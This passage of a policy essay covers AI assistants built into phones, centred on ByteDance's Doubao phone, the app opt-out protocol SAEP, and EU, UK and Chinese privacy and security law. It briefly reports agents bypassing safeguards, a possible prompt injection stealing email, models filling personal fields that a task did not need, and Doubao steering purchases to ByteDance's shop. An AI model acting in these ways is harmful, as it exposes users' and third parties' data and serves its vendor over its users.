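A shopping app would refuse to let an assistant compare prices to protect its income, not to prevent fraud. 证券时报's *豆包手机来了，与主流应用合作模式明确* explains that when an assistant goes straight to a product, the user sees fewer adverts and the app learns less about what the user likes.

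Tencent has long kept other companies out of WeChat. In 2017 Huawei's Honor Magic phone suggested restaurants based on the owner's WeChat conversations, and Tencent reported Huawei to regulators for violating privacy, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). Huawei answered that the data belonged to the users. In 2020 Tencent cited privacy again when it blocked links to work apps from Alibaba and ByteDance.

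WeChat has since agreed to work with assistants from Huawei and Xiaomi. The phone's assistant passes a request to an agent that WeChat controls, so WeChat knows who is asking and can limit what happens next. This resolves the security objection to imitated taps. But 虎嗅网 reports that WeChat left ByteDance out of these deals. Doubao's new version also supports communication between agents, so competition explains the omission better than security does.

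ByteDance also has much to gain. A shopping app records only what people do inside it, whereas Doubao could record what someone wanted, which shops they compared and why they gave up. 唐 (2026), in *关于豆包手机二代，我最关心这10个问题*, argues that this record is the phone's most underrated benefit for ByteDance, since it could improve recommendations and advertising. ByteDance could also earn commission on orders.

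In a September 2026 test of the second Doubao phone, described in *一手实测努比亚“豆包AI手机”，支付环节交还用户执行*, 吕 (2026) asked Doubao for a hot latte. Taobao's delivery service and JD.com, which compete with ByteDance, did not support the request, so Doubao suggested ordering through ByteDance's Douyin, where it picked a coffee shop. Sacks writes that some people in China have proposed using competition law to stop Doubao from directing owners to Douyin's shop.

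ByteDance approached the phone makers Honor, Samsung and Oppo before it settled on ZTE, according to 虎嗅网's *「豆包二代手机」幕后* (2026). Caixin reports that most manufacturers refused to give ByteDance the deep access it wanted because of competition and concerns about data security. Many were building their own assistants.

A security argument can be sound even when the company making it has a commercial motive. Agricultural Bank of China objected to Doubao even though it doesn't compete with ByteDance for shoppers or advertisers. The apps' argument about payments would hold even if nobody stood to lose any advertising, but their argument about price comparison looks much more like a defence of their business.

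### The protocol of September 2026

ByteDance released a consumer version of Doubao on 14 September 2026, and two days later ZTE began selling the Nubia NaviX Ultra, a phone with Doubao built in, from 5,999 yuan. Popa (2026) reported in *China is rebuilding the smartphone around AI agents* that StepFun, a Chinese AI company, and Honor had already shown similar phones in July. StepFun had made agreements with Alipay, the delivery company Meituan and the taxi service Didi before mass-producing its phone.

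The new Doubao tries an app's own interface first and imitates taps only as a fallback. ByteDance published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) to let developers refuse this fallback. They can forbid it entirely or forbid only certain actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026). A social network could, for example, let Doubao search for posts but not publish or delete them. Developers can also check logs to see what Doubao did and why.

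For the first 30 days, Doubao operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps, and apps whose developers had agreed. After that, the rule changed for developers who had not replied.

| The developer's answer | 14 September to 14 October 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Doubao may operate the app | Doubao may operate the app |
| Refuses | Doubao may not | Doubao may not |
| Doesn't reply | Doubao may not | ByteDance gradually allows it, depending on the app's risk |

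*151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* (李, 2026) reports that 151 apps had refused by the end of the 30 days. Of these, 65 were from Tencent and its associates and 23 from Alibaba and its associates, together 58% of the total. Pinduoduo, Meituan, the state-owned bank ICBC and two competing AI assistants, DeepSeek and Kimi, also refused. Developers can still refuse later, and ByteDance says it will promptly switch off Doubao's access if they do.

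SAEP is close to the developer opt-out that Signal wants from Apple and Google, but ByteDance makes the promise, not the operating system's designer. It also shows what users lose when they can't override a refusal. When 吕 asked Doubao to reply to a WeChat message, it declined and warned that the account could be suspended. DoNews' *二代豆包手机，还没解决旧问题* (2026) reports that Doubao couldn't order takeaway through Taobao, Meituan or JD.com, and that some owners said Tencent's game Honor of Kings had thrown them out when they logged in on the phone. People who bought the phone to compare prices across shops have an assistant that buys mostly from ByteDance.

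ByteDance will treat a developer's silence as permission unless it considers the app too risky. Large companies have lawyers who read ByteDance's emails, but the developer of a small diary app may have missed the notice. Consent from both owners and developers now depends partly on documents that many of them will never open.

### What Chinese rules require

An industry body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, published guidelines for AI agents on the day the first Doubao phone went on sale. Under the guidelines, which are not law, an agent must not imitate a user to get past another app's verification. The committee also favours dual authorisation, in which both the user and the app agree, but concedes that a robust system for this will take time.

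China appears to have no binding rule on whether a phone's assistant needs an app's permission. In March 2026 Sacks found nothing to stop other manufacturers from granting permissions like INJECT_EVENTS to AI. Lawyers had noticed the gap before Doubao. Ren Longlong, who teaches law at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, said in 2025 that existing data laws left grey areas around phone agents (王, 2025).

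Regulators may have preferred to watch first, as people in the industry told Sacks in Beijing. Media reports in December 2025 said the authorities had summoned ByteDance's executives, but a person familiar with the matter denied this in TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025). In July 2026 the internet regulator listed seven on-device AI services that had completed the required registration, including the Nubia phone's model and those of Apple, Huawei and Samsung. Registration made it possible to sell the phone, but it did not give Doubao the right to access anyone's app.

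Researchers and industry groups have made more specific proposals. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University wants a standard, possibly mandatory, that requires the assistant to return control to the owner before a risky action such as a transfer. An alliance of financial technology companies has published recommendations for banks. Others suggest that phones should process chat logs and photo albums locally.

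### One approval, many later acts

Even if the owner's permission were enough, the owner would need to understand what they were agreeing to. When first switched on, the second Doubao phone asks the owner for permissions covering notes, alarms, recordings and Doubao's memory of the owner's habits. On the first phone, that memory was off unless the owner found the setting and turned it on. Asking during setup is more open than hiding the feature in a menu, but the owner has to answer before knowing what Doubao will do with the access.

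Doubao normally returns control of the phone to its owner for payment. But for taxis ordered through Caocao, a ride-hailing service, the owner can switch on payment without a password inside Doubao. After that one approval, each new ride presumably needs only a spoken request. Ren advises people to turn this kind of authorisation off for phone agents.

Studies of ordinary app permissions suggest that many people grant them without looking. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an Android app, and that only 3% of those surveyed online could correctly answer three questions about them. Android has since replaced the long lists they studied with separate requests, which are easier to understand.

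A second study is closer to the problem with assistants. Primal Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones that recorded each time an app used a permission. After a week, the participants looked at examples from their own phones. At least 80% of them would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked more than a third of the requests. Most objected to an app using a permission at a moment they didn't expect, for a purpose they couldn't see, rather than to the permission itself.

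Nobody appears to have published a similar study of people using a built-in assistant. The gap between what users approve and what the software then does is probably wider with an assistant, because its next task depends on the next request, while an app with access to the contact list uses it for a few predictable things. Wang Yuan, a Chinese scholar of data law, argues that a company can't state its final purpose in advance if the agent chooses its own steps. He recommends consent that changes with the task, though he too warns against asking users too often.

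A test of AI models suggests that asking for permission at the start of a task would also fail to prevent some unnecessary disclosures. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models 300 harmless tasks in ten simulated phone apps and recorded which personal details the models entered. The most common failure was filling in fields that the task didn't require. If an owner approved a restaurant booking, an assistant might therefore also enter a date of birth because the form had a box for it. These failures resulted from thoroughness, not an attack. No model did best at both finishing tasks and protecting privacy.

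The assistant could leave optional boxes empty unless the owner says otherwise, which would be less tiresome than another pop-up. This default protects people who never read the settings, who are the majority according to Felt's figures.

### People who never agreed

When Doubao works in a chat app, its screenshots include messages from the owner's friends. Those friends have not agreed to this, and SAEP gives them no role. It records whether the developer gives permission, and the owner's instruction supplies the remaining permission.

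WeChat's refusal to give Doubao access protects the people who wrote the messages, but WeChat doesn't represent them. If the terms suit its owner, Tencent, the company can open the same conversations to Huawei's or Xiaomi's assistant without asking them.

An assistant makes disclosing other people's messages much more routine, although recipients could always show them to someone else. Passing on a friend's secret is usually a deliberate choice, but someone who asks Doubao to find a restaurant address in a chat may upload the secret too, simply because both were on the screen.

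It is hard to rely on trust in individual people in a group chat. If one person in ten uses an assistant that uploads screenshots of chats, and people choose their assistants independently, each member of a group of 20 faces about an 86% chance that at least one of the other 19 uses such an assistant.

Asking every member each time would be unworkable, and letting any one member ban assistants, as Fight for the Future proposes, would give that person control over how the others use their phones. Local processing is a more practical compromise. If the assistant read only the message the owner pointed to, on the phone, and kept no copy, the sender would have to trust the recipient and the recipient's phone, but not ByteDance's servers. Doubao instead uploads the whole screen at each step.

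## How far privacy and security law restrains built-in assistants

When an assistant reads a friend's message off the screen, the friend usually has no claim against the phone's owner under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR exempts what people do for purely personal or household reasons, but not the companies that supply the technology they use. If Apple or Google receives the message, the company needs a legal ground for using the friend's data as well as the owner's. Britain kept a very similar law after leaving the EU.

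### What the GDPR requires of a screen reader

Under the GDPR's rule of data minimisation, a company may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Article 25 extends this to default settings, including how much data the company collects and how long it keeps it. If a user asks the assistant to add a friend's biopsy to the calendar, the assistant needs the message that gives the date. A vendor that uploaded the whole screen would have to explain why that message wasn't enough.

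The GDPR's rule that companies may collect only the data they need for a stated purpose is weaker for open-ended features, because the vendor writes the purpose. Recall is meant to help owners find anything they have seen, so it arguably needs pictures of everything. The GDPR also requires purposes to be specific, but lawyers can argue about whether "help with whatever the owner asks next" is specific enough.

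The rule on defaults is easier to apply. Microsoft would have had trouble defending its original plan to switch Recall on for everyone. Apple asks owners to opt in to Siri AI, but the assistant can then read every app they haven't excluded. Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months unless the owner changes the period. A regulator could reasonably ask Apple and Google why they need those defaults.

A vendor can justify using the owner's data by the owner's consent or by its contract with the owner. Using the data in a friend's messages to the owner is harder to justify, because the friend has neither consented nor made a contract with the vendor. The vendor probably has to rely on "legitimate interests" instead, which means it must have a legitimate reason to use the data, must need the data for that reason, and must show that the friend's rights don't outweigh it. The last condition depends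 partly on what the friend would reasonably expect, and people may not yet expect a phone's assistant to read what they send.

Health data has stronger protection, and a company generally needs explicit consent or another narrow exception to use it. In a 2023 ruling against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection covers people who don't use the service as well as those who do. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, and the European Commission (2025) cite the ruling in draft guidelines. Read literally, it could mean that an assistant needs the friend's explicit consent before it sends the biopsy message to a server. An email service that stores the message would need that consent too, but regulators don't generally treat email that way. A vendor could answer that it only handles the message on the owner's behalf, but that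 defense fails if it also keeps the message for its own purposes, such as training a model.

It is also unclear how far the GDPR covers an assistant that works entirely on the device. The law's main duties fall on whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A vendor that never receives the data may not meet that definition, and the GDPR only encourages product makers to design for privacy. The GDPR may therefore regulate on-device assistants the least, even though they best protect messages from the vendor.

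### The rule on reading a user's device

Under Article 5(3) of an older law, the ePrivacy Directive, a company needs consent to read information stored on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. Most people know the rule from cookie banners, but it also covers a phone's own software. In December 2022 the French regulator CNIL fined Apple €8 million for using identifiers on iPhones to target App Store adverts without valid consent.

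Under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, a company doesn't need separate consent to use data to carry out a user's request, but it does need consent to use the same data to improve its product. Siri has to read the screen to answer an owner's question about something on it, so Apple probably doesn't need separate consent for that. The answer is less clear for Magic Cue, because the owner agreed to the feature once and didn't request each suggestion.

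By that test, some of the data flows that researchers have measured look hard to defend. Magid's and Leith's tests indicated that Apple didn't need to receive copies of dictated WhatsApp messages to send them, or to record every tap in the App Store to install apps. Apple might reply that owners had consented, or that it needed some of the data for security. The EDPB and European Commission accept security as a reason for skipping consent, but only if the purpose is well specified and serves the user. They say that fighting advertising fraud, for example, doesn't qualify.

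This rule also has a gap for local processing. In guidance finalised in 2024, the EDPB said that an app can use information on the device without triggering Article 5(3), as long as nothing leaves the device. Recall's pictures would mostly fall outside the rule, even though they are among the most sensitive records a computer can hold.

### What the draft guidelines add

The draft guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Markets Act (DMA) leave out Article 6(7) of the DMA, the basis for the European Commission's order to open Android to rival assistants. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group often critical of technology regulation, objected that the omission wrongly implies that Article 6(7) poses no serious privacy problems. The objection looks stronger since July 2026, when the Commission gave rivals a right to access live sound and screen contents. The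 Commission was still calling the guidelines a draft that month.

Their advice on another part of the DMA, Article 5(2), could affect Gemini directly. Under that article, a gatekeeper needs consent before it combines personal data from its main platforms, which for Google include Search, Maps, YouTube and Android, with data from its other services. If Gemini combined someone's Maps history with their YouTube viewing to suggest a restaurant, Google might need their permission, and separate permission to use the data for advertising or product development. Anyone who refused should get an equivalent but less personalised service, and Google couldn't ask again for a year.

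The DMA doesn't require consent when one service uses another's data to support that other service, so Google could argue that an assistant supports the operating system. Even then, the EDPB and Commission would limit Google to the data strictly necessary for the task and let it keep that data only while the task lasts.

The guidelines also discuss apps installed from outside a gatekeeper's store. The gatekeeper may let device owners restrict an app's access to photos or location, for example to a single use, but it must offer the same choice for its own services. It must also choose the effective privacy measures that obstruct rivals least. The same reasoning may apply to any warnings that Google requires from rival assistants.

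Google can make searches anonymous before sharing them, which gave the Commission a technical option that it lacks for Android. In comments to the Commission in May, the EDPB pointed out that this anonymisation protects only the person searching, and that the GDPR still applies to anyone else whose data is in the search (Talus, 2026). An assistant can't work with anonymous messages, so on Android people have to rely on consent, Google's checks on some features and the general law.

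### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, regulates the security of products, so it can apply to an assistant even if the vendor never receives any data. Makers of hardware and software must assess the risks, choose secure default settings, limit the ways an attacker could get in, and process only the data the product needs. They must also fix flaws, normally for at least five years after sale. The Act lists operating systems as important products, whose makers must follow recognised standards in full or pay for an outside assessment. Kleidermacher and Liderman point to a draft standard for operating systems that covers access control and memory isolation.

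These duties start in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw, even in a product already on sale. The main duties apply to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027. Since August 2025, phones have also had to meet narrower rules on privacy and fraud under the Radio Equipment Directive.

The Act could reopen the question of what counts as a vulnerability, which vendors have so far decided for themselves. Microsoft decided that Hagenah's way of copying Recall's pictures was not a vulnerability, because Recall was working as designed. The Act's definition is broader, covering any weakness that an attacker can exploit. If criminals began using the method, Microsoft might have to report it even if the company still did not consider it a vulnerability. Vendors could presumably have to report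 a prompt injection that stole people's email as well.

Google argues that the Cyber Resilience Act conflicts with the DMA. Kleidermacher and Liderman quote the testing company DEKRA, which says that the DMA is meant to open powerful functions to outside agents, while the Cyber Resilience Act "seeks to keep the device's exposure to a minimum". There is a tension, but "conflict" seems too strong. The Act requires makers to limit interfaces according to the risk but doesn't forbid them. Google already has to secure the interfaces that Gemini uses. A rival assistant is also a software product, so its developer will have its own duties under the Act. The European Commission says both the Act and the GDPR continue to apply.

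Google's argument is most persuasive for ambient data, which the certification scheme doesn't cover. Some assistants may also get deep access before their developers have to meet the new security rules, because Google must open most of the Android features by 1 August 2027, four months before the Act's main duties begin.

### What British and Irish regulators have done

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked Microsoft about Recall within days of its announcement in May 2024. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU privacy regulator for many American technology companies, told Fortune (2024) that it had contacted Microsoft too. Microsoft responded in the BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots* that a hacker would need to get hold of the computer, unlock it and sign in to get Recall's data. Beaumont soon showed that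 ordinary malware could take the data without any of those steps.

Neither regulator appears to have published an outcome. They may have influenced Microsoft's redesign in private.

In January 2026 the ICO published a report on AI agents in general, with four scenarios for the next two to five years. The law blog Inside Privacy notes that the ICO did not intend the report as guidance or formal regulation. The ICO (2026) promised to monitor agents during the year and work with developers so that they understood the law.

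On 8 October the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) lists Apple, Google and Microsoft among them. The companies agreed to explain more clearly how they use personal data for training and to make it easier for people to exercise their rights. These promises don't limit what an assistant may read on a phone.

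The ICO also contacted several developers after reports that agents had bypassed safeguards, and it collected evidence on agents until 20 November. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Heaton points out that a business using an agent carries most of the legal responsibility for it. When the agent is on a private phone, no such business is involved, so the vendor is the only company a regulator can easily hold responsible.

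On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* that several companies had planned to train AI models on data that their agents took from people's private messages. After the regulator objected, the companies promised not to. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR and a serious intrusion on both users and the people who write to them, who probably don't know that an agent is involved. Several companies also made commitments about sensitive data such as health records, though talks on this are continuing.

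This result is important because it protects people who never chose an assistant, but it covers only training. An agent may still read a friend's message to answer its owner's question, and the vendor may still keep a copy for other reasons. The regulator didn't name the companies, so phone owners can't tell whether the promise covers their assistant. If Google is one of the companies, the promise should cover a friend's message that ends up in a Gemini chat, since the regulator refers to data extracted "through interactions with an agent".

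Ireland's Data Protection Commission often discusses products with companies before they launch them in Europe. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this process as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The regulator can change a design before it affects anyone, which an inquiry years later can't do. But outsiders don't see what a company proposed or exactly what it promised, and the regulator would need to take further action if the company broke a promise.

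### Orders about other products

Regulators elsewhere have used stronger powers against similar products. The closest American case concerned Alexa, the assistant in Amazon's speakers. The US government accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and failing to honour parents' requests to delete them. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and accept a court order requiring it to delete some of the data.

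Other cases concerned training or downloaded apps. Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, then let it resume in August after Meta agreed to changes. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 while the regulator examined it, and restored them in April. Italy's order against DeepSeek also concerned the company's own service. These cases show that privacy regulators can act within weeks, but they didn't settle how much of a phone's screen its built-in assistant may read.

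### Public bodies that switched the features off

Some public bodies have acted without waiting for a regulator. On 16 February 2026 the European Parliament told its members that it had disabled built-in AI features on their work devices. Its technical support desk said some features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have done itself, according to Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*. The Parliament thought it safer to keep the features off until it had worked out how much data the vendors received.

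The European Parliament wouldn't say which AI features it had disabled on lawmakers' devices. Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns* mentions writing tools and virtual assistants on tablets, and reports that the decision did not affect most outside apps. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* reports that the measure also covered laptops and was temporary. The OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026) classes the measure as a precaution, with no reported harm.

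The decision supports Whittaker's complaint about documentation, since the Parliament's own technical staff hadn't yet established what the assistants were sending, but it isn't evidence of a leak. The Parliament also advised members to take similar care with their own devices, according to Neowin's *EU Parliament bans AI use on government work devices*. That advice matters because a politician's private phone may hold much the same conversations as the official one, and the Parliament can't switch off features on a phone it doesn't manage.

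The US House of Representatives took a similar step in March 2024, when it barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because it might send House data to unapproved cloud services. In September 2025 the House announced that it would start offering Copilot to members and staff, with stronger data protections. A large institution can refuse a product until the vendor offers better terms, but an individual phone owner usually has to accept the standard ones.

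### Law and public pressure

The Commission's July 2026 decision on Android is binding and directly concerns a built-in assistant, but it gives more companies access to the phone. On privacy, the British and Irish regulators have mostly relied on questions, reports and promises. Counting every binding decision about these assistants would be hard, partly because much of the supervision is private.

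| What changed | What came before it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft made Recall opt-in | Researchers' tests, bad press and regulators' questions | Less than three weeks from the announcement |
| Apple let owners exclude apps from Siri AI | EFF's campaign | About six weeks from the release |
| Several companies dropped plans to train on private messages | The Irish regulator's objections | A matter of weeks |
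| Google must open Android to rival assistants | Proceedings under the DMA | 18 months from the start to the main deadline |

Public pressure has generally produced faster changes than formal proceedings, but the two are hard to separate, since Microsoft knew that regulators were asking about Recall when it changed the design. Regulators can also get quick results when they use emergency powers. In August 2019 Hamburg's data protection authority began proceedings to impose a three-month ban on Google's staff and contractors listening to Assistant recordings, and Google agreed to pause the practice across the EU.

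Public pressure works best when the problem is easy to picture. Most people can understand why Recall, which takes screenshots of the user's computer, might be a bad idea, and the press covered it heavily. Far fewer people noticed Leith's 2021 findings on iPhone telemetry, and his 2026 study found the same problem in later software. Hagenah's second Recall tool also got less attention than his first, and Microsoft did not change the design.

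Regulators could do the most about these less visible problems because they can require a vendor to hand over its records of what data its servers received and how it used that data. Neither Leith nor Magid could see those records.
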